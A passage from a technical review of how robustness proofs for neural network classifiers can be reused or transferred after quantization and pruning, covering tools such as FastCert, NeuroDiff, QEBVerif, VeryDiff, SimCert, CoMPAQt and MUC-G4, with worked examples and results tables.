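Because containment varies so much, Das and colleagues built FastCert, which estimates it for each image before verification begins. FastCert tries one, two and four templates at each candidate layer.

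1. Build the templates from noise on parts of the image.
2. Take 200 sample queries through the prefix and count how many fall inside a template.
3. Compare this estimate of ρ with the break-even rate ρ_min for that layer and number of templates.
4. If several numbers of templates pass, keep the one with the highest containment rate.

FastCert then uses templates at every layer that passed. If none did, it verifies the image without templates.

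Estimates varied substantially with fewer than about 150 samples but stabilized at around 200 samples. After that, sampling error rarely changed the decision. One exception was layer 1 of an MNIST network with two templates, where the estimate stayed close to the threshold even with 600 samples.

FastCert's selection rule is simpler than the cost model would allow. The number of templates that gives the highest containment rate is not necessarily the fastest, because each template adds lookup time. FastCert also tests each layer separately, although templates at layer 3 can only catch queries that layer 2 has missed.

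Profiling is worthwhile only when the workload is large. The queries in the evaluation came from Calzone and CoVerD, two tools that prove robustness to changes in any three pixels by verifying larger sets of pixels. A proof for a set of 30 pixels, for example, covers all 4,060 sets of three within it. If the proof fails, the tools divide the set into smaller ones. This can produce tens or hundreds of thousands of queries per image, and Das and colleagues capped the number at 75,000. The 200 profiling samples are a negligible fraction of 75,000 queries, but they would be more than a quarter of the workload for the 729 patch positions on an MNIST image.

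### Results over 48 configurations

Das and colleagues compared FastCert with ordinary verification and with the fixed policy from earlier work, which uses one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. They tested six networks on each dataset with two query generators and two verifiers (DeepZ and boxes), for 48 configurations in all. They left out networks trained with SABR and TAPS because the verifiers could prove too few of the queries on them. Each network tested received 750,000 queries from 10 images. The table gives the results for DeepZ with queries from Calzone, as speedups relative to verification without templates.

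| Network | Queries proved | Containment, fixed | Containment, FastCert | Speedup, fixed | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CPD medium | 92.4% | 57.8% | 85.2% | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, CPD large | 88.4% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, CPD convolutional | 84.5% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, CURE | 44.5% | 43.7% | 85.3% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| MNIST, PGD | 92.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
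| MNIST, standard | 96.5% | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD medium | 97.6% | 43.1% | 60.9% | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD large | 95.2% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD convolutional | 85.3% | 58.5% | 84.5% | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, CURE | 94.8% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.1% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

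The containment rates appear to be percentages of proved queries only, although the paper does not state this. On the CURE network for MNIST, the verifier proved 44.5% of the queries, so templates can't have contained 85.3% of all of them. If the 85.3% refers to proved queries, templates contained about 38% of all queries.

Across the 48 configurations, the fixed policy ranged from a speedup of 1.91 times to a slowdown of 14%. It was slower than using no templates in 19 of them. FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average and saved about seven hours in total. It was faster in 46 configurations, equal in one and slightly slower in one. Its largest speedup over ordinary verification was 2.10 times.

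The typical gain over ordinary verification was much smaller. The median of FastCert's 48 speedups was just under 1.09, and all those above 1.5 came from the large CPD networks.

Elsewhere, FastCert's main benefit is avoiding slowdowns. Where reuse is hopeless, Das and colleagues report an average slowdown of 10.1% with the fixed policy and 1.6% with FastCert. According to their tables, the first average covers the 19 configurations where the fixed policy lost time, and the second covers the 7 where FastCert did. In those 7, the fixed policy's average slowdown was 11.7%, so FastCert still does better when both are compared on the same configurations.

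A high containment rate doesn't always save much time. On the MNIST network trained with PGD, templates at layers 2 and 3 matched almost nothing. FastCert raised the containment rate to 88.7%, but verification became only 1.17 times as fast, probably because most matches came in late layers, where little work was left to skip.

The slowdowns also show how much time lookups add. When the fixed templates contained none of the queries, verification ran at 0.86 to 0.92 times its normal speed. With up to 75,000 queries per image, building two templates adds almost no time, so the comparisons must have added 9% to 16%. The increase was 9% to 11% with DeepZ and 14% to 16% with boxes. The formula predicts a larger increase with boxes, since a comparison adds proportionally more time when propagation through a layer is faster.

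Raising the lookup term from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the speedup in the favourable example from 2.4 to 2.0. It also increases the break-even containment rate from 3% to 15% at layer 2, and from 14% to 77% at layer 6.

FastCert never exceeded a speedup of 1.08 on the convolutional networks. It could place templates only at the linear layers after the convolutions. The formula overestimates the time saved in such networks if the convolutions take longer than the layers after them. Das and colleagues suggest that a model that estimates each layer's time separately might lead to better choices.

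### What follows for compressed networks

Das and colleagues varied the queries on one network at a time and did not transfer templates to quantized or pruned versions. Their argument about unstable neurons still applies to transfer, because it concerns only the template and the queries inside it, even if the template comes from another network. When a template is carried to a pruned network, any neuron there that is unstable for a query inside the template is also unstable for the template.

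The time model needs only small changes for modified networks. If n of them share the same templates, the template-building time per network falls from λm/r to λm/(nr). Each network also needs a validity check, which adds m(L − k)/(rL), or about 0.001 for one template in the favourable example. Only templates that pass this check count towards ρ.

The effect of training also limits what we can conclude from existing transfer results. Ugare and colleagues tested only networks with certified training against patches, and Das and colleagues later measured the largest speedups on networks of this kind. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, templates at layers 2 and 3 contained no queries even before compression, so there is little reason to expect those templates to work on a slightly rounded version of the network.

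The study can't show how compression affects containment. Removing weights might stabilize more neurons and so make templates more useful, or it might shift the intervals outside the old templates. A layer that FastCert chooses on the original network may also be a poor choice after quantization. A developer could repeat the profiling on each modified network, using only templates that are still valid there, but Das and colleagues did not test this.

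### How large the networks are

The largest network in FastCert's evaluation had 8,448 neurons, and the largest in the transfer experiments of Ugare and colleagues had 8,960. The networks all classified small images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. A more precise verifier would make each match more valuable, but Das and colleagues found one such verifier, DeepPoly, too slow for their workload. Without templates, it took about eight times as long as DeepZ on one MNIST network.

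Fischer and colleagues expect proof sharing to extend to any type of network that has a verifier, and verifiers exist for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. However, a limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that used templates on a transformer.

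## Can a bound on the difference between two networks carry the guarantee?

The transfer methods described so far reuse regions from the old proof. A developer can also leave that proof as it is and prove that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than a certain amount on the input region. If that amount is small enough compared with the margin of the old proof, the modified network has the property too.

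### The margin argument

Suppose the old proof shows that the score of the correct class c exceeds the score of every other class j by at least m throughout the region. Suppose also that no score changes by more than ε when the modified network f′ replaces the original network f. In the worst case, the correct class loses ε and another class gains ε, so for every input x in the region

f′_c(x) − f′_j(x) ≥ (f_c(x) − ε) − (f_j(x) + ε) ≥ m − 2ε.

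If the margin m is greater than 2ε, the correct class still has the highest score everywhere. The margin must also cover rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic.

The verifier can avoid the factor of 2 by directly bounding the change in the gap between two scores. If no gap shrinks by more than η, a margin greater than η is enough.

The argument applies equally to a template. In the example network, the template h1 in [0.5, 1.1], h2 in [0, 0.45] has a margin of 0.05 for d = h1 − h2. Suppose compression changes the last layer to d′ = 0.98·h1 − 1.02·h2. Then

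d′ − d = −0.02·(h1 + h2).

The sum h1 + h2 is at most 1.55 in the template, so the gap shrinks by at most 0.031 and d′ is at least 0.019. The template stays valid, and the verifier doesn't have to run it through the new suffix. Bounding each score separately gives a weaker result. If the two scores are h1 and h2, the larger change is 0.02 × 1.1 = 0.022. Twice that is 0.044, which leaves a margin of only 0.006.

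A direct run would give d′ ≥ 0.98 × 0.5 − 1.02 × 0.45 = 0.031 (coincidentally the same number as the bound on the change). The margin argument gives a slightly weaker bound because it combines two worst cases that occur at different points. The original gap is smallest at h1 = 0.5, while the change is largest at h1 = 1.1.

Bounding the difference can also give a better result than verifying the new network directly if the old proof was more precise. In an earlier section, the change to d′ = 0.9·h1 − 1.1·h2 made the template invalid, and a fresh run with boxes on the first input region gave d′ ≥ 0.10. Boxes bound h1 + h2 by 1.4 on that region, so the gap shrinks by at most 0.14. The zonotope proof of the original network gave a margin of 0.4, so d′ is at least 0.26. This is close to the true minimum of 0.28, even though the verifier used only boxes to bound the change.

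### What the bound leaves open

A bound on the difference between two networks carries a robustness guarantee from the original to the other only if the original has been proved robust with a large enough margin. The bound alone is not enough, because an exact copy of a non-robust network differs from it by zero and has the same adversarial examples. The margin must be proved for the whole region, since the margin measured at the unperturbed image can be much larger than the smallest margin in the region.

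For a single query, bounding the difference between the two networks usually takes longer than verifying the modified network directly, because the verifier has to analyse both networks. It can still be worthwhile when the old proof came from an exact solver that took hours and a rough bound on the difference takes seconds. One difference bound on a large input region also serves every query inside it and every property with enough margin. A developer who has many certificates for the original network could transfer them all by comparing their margins with one number.

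### Following the difference through the layers

Computing an output range for each network and subtracting one from the other gives a very imprecise bound on their difference, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. In the example network, boxes give d the range [0.2, 1.0] on the first input region. Subtracting this range from itself gives [−0.8, 0.8], so the method cannot even show that a network equals its own copy.

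Differential verification follows the difference itself from layer to layer. Let x be the original network's input to some layer, x′ the modified network's input to the same layer, and Δ = x′ − x. The difference between the two weighted sums is

(W′x′ + b′) − (Wx + b) = W′Δ + (W′ − W)x + (b′ − b).

The term W′Δ passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the other two terms add the difference this layer introduces. If compression changed the weights only slightly, W′ − W is small, so this layer adds little even when x has a wide range.

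At a ReLU, the difference passes through unchanged if the neuron is on in both networks and becomes zero if the neuron is off in both. Otherwise, the difference falls between zero and its previous value, because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart.

To see how much this helps, change two layers of the example network at once. Reduce the weight from x1 into h1 to 0.9, and let the last layer compute d′ = 0.98·h1′ − 1.02·h2′. On the first input region, h1 changes by −0.1·x1, which lies in [−0.06, −0.04], and h2 does not change. Both neurons are on throughout the region, so the ReLUs leave these differences alone. At the output,

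d′ − d = 0.98·(h1′ − h1) − 0.02·h1 − 0.02·h2,

which lies between about −0.087 and −0.051. Subtracting the separate output ranges gives about [−0.86, 0.72], more than forty times as wide. With a difference of at most 0.087, the old box margin of 0.2 is enough to carry the property over. With a difference of up to 0.86, it is not.

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced this approach for networks with the same structure and compared it with two ordinary verifiers, ReluVal and DeepPoly, which had to analyse a combined network that outputs the difference. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) refined it by enclosing the difference at each ReLU between linear functions, where ReluDiff often used plain intervals. NeuroDiff was more than 1,000 times as fast as a variant of ReluDiff on many tasks, and at the strict bound of ε = 0.01 it completed 53 more of 142 tasks. On a few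 tasks it was slower by seconds.

### Bounding the error of a fully quantized network

These early tools can handle rounded weights, but many devices also round the value of every neuron. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extended differential verification to this case. A quantized neuron rounds its weighted sum to the nearest point on a grid, then clamps it between zero and the largest representable value. Rounding can add up to half a grid step of error at every hidden neuron. The upper limit also doubles the number of combinations the verifier has to distinguish, from nine to 18, because an original neuron can be on, off or unstable and its quantized counterpart has six possible patterns.

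Their small example shows where the errors come from. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and quantization turns weights such as 1.2 and −0.2 into 1.25 and −0.25. The inputs also differ slightly, because the stored integer 9 stands for 9/16 in the quantized network and 9/15 in the original. Hidden values lie on a grid with steps of 0.25, so rounding adds an error of up to 0.125 at each hidden neuron. On one small input region, the largest quantization error is 0.067, compared with 0.044 if only the weights are rounded. A tool that ignores the rounding of neuron values would therefore report a bound that the real quantized network exceeds.

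The tool can propagate differences as intervals or as symbolic expressions in the input variables, which preserve more of the relation between the networks. If the propagated difference is too large to prove the required bound, the tool encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program and solves it exactly, which makes the method complete, given enough time.

The table compares both versions with subtracting separate ranges, before the exact solver runs, on MNIST networks quantized to 8 bits. Each network had 150 tasks, pairing each of 30 images with five error bounds from 1 to 8. The input region allowed each pixel to change by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels. "Width" is the average width of the error range for the predicted class.

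| Hidden layers | Width, subtraction | Width, intervals | Width, symbolic | Proved, subtraction | Proved, intervals | Proved, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 24.58 | 5.99 | 2.14 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 55.42 | 40.84 | 3.48 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 32.43 | 8.99 | 2.39 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

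Plain intervals help in shallow networks but lose their advantage with depth. The symbolic version remains useful on the largest network, where it took 274 seconds per task, compared with 125 for subtraction. Precision also depends on the number of bits. On the smallest regions for one network from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the symbolic error range had an average width of 0.01 at 10 bits, compared with 3.67 for subtraction. At 4 bits, subtraction was more precise, with an average width of 0.70 compared with 145.7 for the symbolic version. Coarse rounding adds a large error at every layer, and these errors build up in the symbolic analysis. Subtraction does better because the clamp keeps the quantized neurons in a narrow range.

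In a further evaluation on ACAS Xu and the four smaller MNIST networks, Zhang and colleagues solved 60% of the tasks with difference propagation alone and 86% when they added the exact solver, with a limit of one hour per task. They solved 89% when they also gave the solver the difference ranges of the hidden neurons as constraints.

These results are not enough by themselves to transfer a robustness certificate, because for classifiers the tasks bound only the change in the score of the class that the original network predicts. If the original scores are 3 and 2 and the modified scores are 3 and 4, the predicted class's score is unchanged but the classification changes. The margin argument needs a bound on the change in every score, which the propagation algorithm already computes, or in the gaps between scores. With a bound on every score, even the smallest error bound in the table's tasks,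 ε = 1, requires a proven margin of more than 2. Zhang and colleagues do not report margins, so their experiments do not show how many robustness certificates would still hold for the modified networks.

### Equivalence and the role of confidence

Another approach is to prove that the two networks choose the same class for every input in a region. Every classification certificate for that region then carries over, whatever its margin. A small difference in scores does not guarantee this. If one network scores two classes 5.01 and 5.00 and the other scores them 5.00 and 5.01, each score differs by only 0.01, but the networks choose different classes.

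*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies both kinds of equivalence with a tool named VeryDiff. The tool propagates three zonotopes together, one for each network and one for their difference. All three share the input's noise symbols, so the analysis compares the two networks on the same image. Each neuron in a corresponding pair can be on, off or unstable, which gives nine combinations. Six of them need no new approximation of the difference. The other three add a noise symbol, as an unstable ReLU does in an ordinary zonotope. If the result is too imprecise, the tool splits the input region in half and tries again.

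For bounds on the score difference, the median speedup over other equivalence verifiers was more than 10x in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5x in the other. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, the median speedup over α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, was more than 300x.

Differential reasoning did not help the tool prove that two networks always choose the same class, and the margin argument suggests why. A large input region usually contains points where the margin between the original network's top two scores is close to zero, so even a tiny difference between the networks could change the class. If the region is small enough that the old proof already guarantees a single class throughout, proving that the networks agree amounts to verifying the modified network directly.

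Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. A classifier often turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If the original network gives class c a probability of at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ, so

f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

The confidence threshold thus guarantees a minimum gap between the top two scores. A confidence of 90% means a gap of at least 2.2, and 99% means at least 4.6. If no score changes by more than 1, the networks must agree wherever the original network's confidence exceeds about 88%.

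VeryDiff can do better than this simple calculation because it combines the zonotopes in a linear program instead of reducing them to one number. For this confidence-based property, it certified 327% more queries than α,β-CROWN. The old robustness certificate carries over if the original network stays above the threshold throughout the certified region. An ordinary certificate doesn't establish this, since the correct class can be barely more probable than the next class throughout the region, so the developer needs the proven margin here too.

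### A guarantee for most of the region

A proof that two networks differ by at most ε on every input fails if they differ by more than ε at a single point. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead checks whether the difference stays within ε on at least a share γ of the input region's volume. The method accepts quantized and pruned networks.

The probability in Li and colleagues' guarantee is over inputs. Both networks are fixed, and the calculation assumes that each input value is drawn independently from its allowed interval, for instance uniformly. They call γ a confidence level, but it does not measure how sure the verifier is. A certificate with γ = 99.99% proves that a random input from the region has at least a 99.99% chance of producing a difference within ε, but it does not identify which inputs belong to the remaining 0.01%.

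The tool puts pruned neurons back into the modified network with their output fixed at zero. The two networks then have matching layers, and the difference at a removed neuron is its value in the original network. The tool next propagates the difference symbolically to obtain two linear functions of the input, L(x) and U(x), that bound it below and above. The remaining task is to bound how often U exceeds ε or L falls below −ε.

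The earlier framework PROVEN does this with Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only how far each input can vary. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which also considers the variance. If U has mean μ, variance σ² and maximum deviation M from its mean, and t = ε − μ is positive, then

P(U > ε) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

They apply the same bound to L and subtract both failure probabilities from 1. Compression usually changes the output by a similar amount across the region, so the variance is small, which makes the bound tighter.

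In their illustration, one input x is uniform on [−1, 1], with L(x) = 0.09x − 0.45, U(x) = 0.03x + 0.40 and ε = 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs are within the limit, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. Both are far below the 77.8% that the linear functions themselves guarantee, since U never exceeds 0.43 and L falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56. The exact calculation is easy with one input, but a general inequality is more practical with thousands. As the example shows, the inequality's guarantee can be much lower than the exact figure.

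The certified radius is the largest perturbation for which the tool can prove the required share. On MNIST networks with 15 perturbed pixels, Bernstein's inequality gave a certified radius 44% to 64% larger than Hoeffding's did. The following results are for 30 perturbed pixels on a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons. "Worst case" is the radius for which NeuroDiff can prove the bound for every input.

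| Pruned | Allowed difference ε | Radius, worst case | Radius, 99.99%, PROVEN | Radius, 99.99%, SimCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

The radius rises again at 15% because the allowed difference is larger. Allowing exceptions in 0.01% of the region increased the radius by 9% to 20% over the worst case. This is a modest gain for giving up a proof that covers every input, especially as the worst-case bounds are already small. A proven margin of more than 0.24 would guarantee full robustness even at the highest pruning rate tested. Li and colleagues did not test heavier pruning, where worst-case bounds are more likely to fail.

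A probabilistic certificate combined with a margin greater than 2ε shows that the modified network chooses the correct class on at least a share γ of the region. If ten scores are certified separately at 99.99% each, the exceptions can add up to 0.1% of the region, so the combined guarantee is 99.9%. This may be adequate for random sensor noise that matches the assumed distribution, but it does not establish robustness against an attacker, who looks for the exceptions. A four-pixel patch with 256 brightness levels per pixel allows about 4.3 billion images, and 0.01% of them is about 430,000.

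### Checking agreement while the network runs

A system can detect possible disagreements as they occur instead of ruling out every disagreement in advance. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, do this with an algorithm named CoMPAQt. Their system needs only the output of the quantized network. Running the original network as well would reveal every disagreement but defeat the purpose of quantization.

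It relies on disagreements occurring near a decision boundary. In their example, a 4-bit network and its floating-point original disagree on the input (0.7, 0). The original gives scores of 0 and 0.01, while rounding raises the quantized network's first score to about 0.06, above its second. On the input (0.8, 0), the two networks' first scores are about 0.09 and 0.13, both well above 0.01, so the networks agree.

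Before deployment, CoMPAQt computes an upper bound on the quantized network's confidence over all inputs where its answer differs from the original network's. If the quantized network's confidence on a new input exceeds this bound, its answer must match the original's. CoMPAQt applies the threshold to the quantized network because that network runs on the device. VeryDiff's property applies it to the original network, which suits a proof made in advance.

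Computing the bound is difficult because it must hold for every possible input, not just for a small region around an image. An 8-bit ReLU neuron's value also rises in steps, so it has 2⁸ linear pieces instead of the usual two. CoMPAQt encloses the steps in a parallelogram, which needs only two binary variables per neuron, and adds constraints that link each quantized neuron to its counterpart in the original network. Because the parallelogram only approximates the steps, the bound may be higher than necessary. The system may then reject some correct answers, but it never accepts one on which the two networks disagree.

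What happens to a distrusted answer determines whether the old certificate applies. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose two systems:

- One passes the input to networks of increasing precision until an answer is certain to match the original's. In the worst case, this requires a network that always agrees, such as the original itself. The system returns the original network's class on every input, so every certificate about the original's class applies to it, even one with a tiny margin.
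- The other tries several low-precision networks. If it can't trust any of them, it returns an answer with a warning. The old certificate covers only answers without a warning.

On MNIST, ACAS Xu and two tabular datasets, the first system reduced computation by an average factor of 3.8 compared with the original floating-point network. Ordinary quantized networks reduced computation by a further factor of 1.4 but did not match the original on every test input. The system with warnings reduced computation by a factor of 4.1 and agreed with the original on 99.994% of test inputs. In a flight simulation with ACAS Xu, the corrected system reproduced the original's trajectories, while those of ordinary quantized networks deviated by 65.83 miles.

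In both cases the guarantee applies to the whole system. If a developer removes the check and deploys only the low-precision network, the old certificate no longer applies. The certificate also doesn't cover properties that depend on the exact scores, because the system guarantees only the class. If a device has enough memory for the more precise networks, this approach is the most direct way to keep a classification certificate after quantization, because it needs neither a template nor a margin. An attacker could trigger the fallback repeatedly by choosing inputs near the decision boundary, which would reduce the saving but leave the answers correct.

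### Lifting a proof from a smaller network

The margin argument works in either direction. If a small network has a proven margin greater than 2ε and its scores stay within ε of a larger network's throughout the region, the larger network has the property too. A developer can therefore build a small network purely for verification and transfer the result to the large one. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok et al., 2020) does this by grouping neurons that behave similarly on sample inputs, replacing each group with one representative, and bounding the resulting error for ReLU networks.

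Suppose a larger version of the example network has three hidden neurons,

g1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), g2 = ReLU(1.05·x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and computes D = 0.5·g1 + 0.5·g2 − h2. The first two neurons have almost the same value, so g1 can represent both. It takes over the sum of their outgoing weights, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the result is the familiar network d = h1 − h2. On the first input region, the two outputs differ by 0.5·(g2 − g1) = 0.025·x1, which is at most 0.015. The box proof for the small network has a margin of 0.2, so the property also holds for the large one.

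The samples are used only to pick candidate neurons for merging. Two neurons can have similar values on every sample and differ elsewhere in the region, so the guarantee depends on the error bound. Merging neurons whose values differ more gives a smaller network but a larger error, which eventually exceeds the margin.

A pruned or quantized network that already exists can also serve as the small network. A developer who has verified it could bound its difference from the original with any of the methods above and transfer the result. This saves time only if the proof is the slow part, as with an exact solver, because bounding the difference still requires analyzing the large network. If verifying the small network produces a counterexample, the developer can run that input through the large network. If the large network classifies it correctly, the counterexample came from the merging, and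 the property remains undecided.

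## Which other parts of a proof can be reused after compression?

Templates come from proofs that enclose the values in each layer. An exact solver instead splits a query into cases and rules them out one by one. Randomized smoothing, a statistical method, counts how often a classifier gives the same answer on noisy copies of an image. Both methods leave records that can speed up verification of a modified network, although neither record is a region at a layer.

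### Neuron states that rule out a violation

Once a verifier fixes every ReLU neuron as on or off, the network computes a linear function, and a linear-programming (LP) solver can decide whether any input in the region violates the property. An exact verifier therefore picks an unstable neuron, creates one branch for "on" and one for "off", and splits each branch further until the LP solver finds a violation or rules one out in that branch.

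A few neuron states are often enough to rule out a violation. An unsatisfiable core is a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once, and it is minimal if removing any one of them lets the rest hold together. The input region, the network's equations and the violation are the same in every branch, so the verifier needs to store only the core's neuron states.

Suppose the verifier has to prove a stricter property, d > 0.3, on the wider region of the example network, where x1 is in [0.2, 0.6] and x2 is in [0.2, 0.4]. It first replaces the unstable neuron h2 with a triangle. In this triangle, the neuron's output is at least 0, at least its input, and at most the line that joins the two end points of the ReLU graph. This gives d ≥ 0.27, which is too weak to prove the property, so the verifier splits on h2.

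- If h2 is on, d = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.4.
- If h2 is off, d = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.4.

Neither branch allows d ≤ 0.3, so "h2 on" and "h2 off" are both cores. If the solver had also fixed h1 as on in the first branch, it could drop h1's state, because h1 is on throughout the region. It could not drop h2's state, because the bound would fall back to 0.27.

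### How MUC-G4 reuses the cores

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) applies this idea to quantized and pruned networks. The tool, named after minimal unsatisfiable cores, combines the solver Z3, which handles the on/off choices, with an LP solver, which handles the arithmetic.

1. Verify the original network by splitting. To choose the next neuron, compute |u + l| / (u + |l|) from its bounds l and u. The score is near zero when the interval extends equally far on both sides of zero, and splitting such a neuron tightens the problem most.
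2. Whenever a branch closes, remove neuron states that the contradiction doesn't need and store the remaining core. Skip any later branch that contains this core.
3. For the compressed network, first examine the branches that the original run left undecided. Then solve each stored core again with the new weights.
4. If a core no longer rules out a violation, search the branches that contain it. Leave out the branches covered by cores that still hold.

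If the original network had a counterexample, the tool starts with the branch that contained it, moves outwards to the undecided branches, and checks the cores last.

In a completed proof, every combination of neuron states contains at least one core, regardless of the weights. If every core still rules out a violation in the compressed network, then no combination allows one and the property holds. Rechecking the cores requires bounds from the compressed network, because compression can make a stable neuron unstable.

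Suppose quantization changes the last layer of the example to d = 0.98·h1 − 1.02·h2. Then d is at least 0.376 with h2 on and at least 0.392 with h2 off. Both cores remain valid, and two LP runs complete the new proof. Suppose instead that a larger change gives h1 = ReLU(0.6·x1 + x2). The "h2 off" core remains valid, with d ≥ 0.32, but with h2 on, the input (0.6, 0.2) gives d = 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16, which violates the property. The verifier finds this counterexample by searching only the branch with h2 on.

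A minimized core covers more branches because it has fewer states, but it also has fewer constraints, so changing the weights is more likely to remove the contradiction. A state that the old proof did not need may be necessary in the new one. The search in step 4 can add such states back, so a failed core adds time but does not make the result wrong.

Removing states one at a time takes an LP run for each attempt. *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that can shorten this for a single network by tracing which bounds a contradiction used and keeping only the neuron decisions behind them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made the verifier Marabou's proofs about ten times smaller on several benchmarks by removing unneeded steps. Neither method checks whether the smaller proofs still hold after the network is compressed.

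Pruning is easy to express in MUC-G4 because the tool represents a removed connection as a weight of zero, and a removed neuron as one with all its connections removed. The neuron keeps its place in the constraints, so its old states remain meaningful, whereas a template at that layer would be lost. Li and Li assume that pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Fine-tuning would break this assumption, but the verifier could still run the same checks with the new weights.

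### How many cores survive

For quantization, Li and Li used the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, and two safety properties. For pruning, they trained eight small MNIST networks, with 2 to 12 hidden layers and 20 to 200 hidden neurons in total, and removed 20% of the connections. They verified each on four images with noise of 0.1.

| Measure | Quantized ACAS Xu | Pruned MNIST |
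|---|---|---|
| Proofs with at least 95% of cores still valid | 94.2% | not reported |
| Proofs with at least 80% of cores still valid | 100% | 47.2% |
| Proofs with at most 20% of cores still valid | 0% | 16.7% |
| Average speedup over the same solver without cores | 14.1 | 9.2 |
| Previously undecided cases now solved | over 34.2% | over 19.0% |

At least 90% of the cores survived in every ACAS Xu case, and all of them survived in 17.4% of cases. Survival varied much more among the pruned networks. On three pruning problems, the cores made verification much slower because they sent the search in unhelpful directions. Most of the ACAS Xu cases without a speedup had a counterexample, and the slowdown in those cases was minor.

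Li and Li conclude that quantization preserves neurons' on/off patterns better than pruning does. This is plausible, since rounding moves every weight a little while pruning can remove a connection on which a contradiction depends. But the networks and properties in the experiment changed along with the type of compression, so any of the three could explain the difference. Li and Li also don't give the number of bits, and the gap could narrow or reverse with coarse quantization.

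The speedups also need careful interpretation. Both averages leave out problems on which neither method finished in time, and a few very large ratios can dominate an average. The baseline was Li and Li's own solver, which passes every branch to a conventional LP solver. They chose it to keep existing verifiers' search strategies from affecting the comparison, and they acknowledge that it limits overall performance. A speedup of 14 over this baseline therefore doesn't show that MUC-G4 is faster than a leading verifier run from scratch. Li and Li suggest replacing the LP solver with such a verifier, but they did not test this.

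### Why learned conflicts need fixed weights

When the weights stay the same, a verifier can sometimes reuse a core without checking it again. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that stores each combination of neuron states it has ruled out, called a conflict. The verifier can reuse a conflict in a later query if that query refines the earlier one. This means that both queries concern the same network, the new input region lies inside the old one, and every output that counts as a violation in the new query also did in the old one.

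Suppose an input x satisfied the new query's constraints and produced the forbidden combination of neuron states. The same x would lie in the old input region, produce the same neuron states and give an output that is also a violation under the old query. The old proof ruled this out, so no such x exists.

In the example, narrowing x1 from [0.2, 0.6] to [0.4, 0.6] refines the query, so the conflict "h2 on" can be reused without rechecking. This reasoning fails if the network changes to h1 = ReLU(0.6·x1 + x2), because the same input may then produce different neuron states or a different output. At (0.6, 0.2), h2 is on in both networks, but d is 0.4 in the original and 0.16 in the modified one. A verifier that kept both old conflicts without checking them would discard every branch, including the one with this counterexample, and certify a false property.

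When the weights stay the same, a second solver reasons about the inherited conflicts using only whether each neuron is on or off. It can close a branch that contains a known conflict or infer a neuron's state. For example, if h1 and h2 cannot both be on, fixing h1 as on forces h2 off. Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou and tested it on sequences of related queries.

| Task | Time without reuse | Time with reuse | Speedup | Tasks solved |
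|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe noise level, 1,000 MNIST images | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 1.35 | 160 → 185 |
| Splitting the input region, 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 1.92 | 489 → 491 |

Few inherited conflicts saved work immediately. In the first task, the verifier recorded 107 conflicts per image on average, and they closed a branch or fixed a neuron 8 times. Elsaleh and colleagues do not minimize their conflicts, and suggest that shorter ones might be more effective. In a third task, which looked for the pixels that determine a classification, reuse made little difference to the final result, but the search often reached a small set of pixels sooner.

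These speedups are smaller than those of MUC-G4, but the results aren't comparable because Elsaleh and colleagues used an established verifier and changed the queries, while Li and Li used a basic solver and changed the network. Exact verifiers can also reuse the search tree. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes methods that use the original network's tree to decide which branches to expand for a network with the same architecture and similar weights.

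### Certificates from noisy samples

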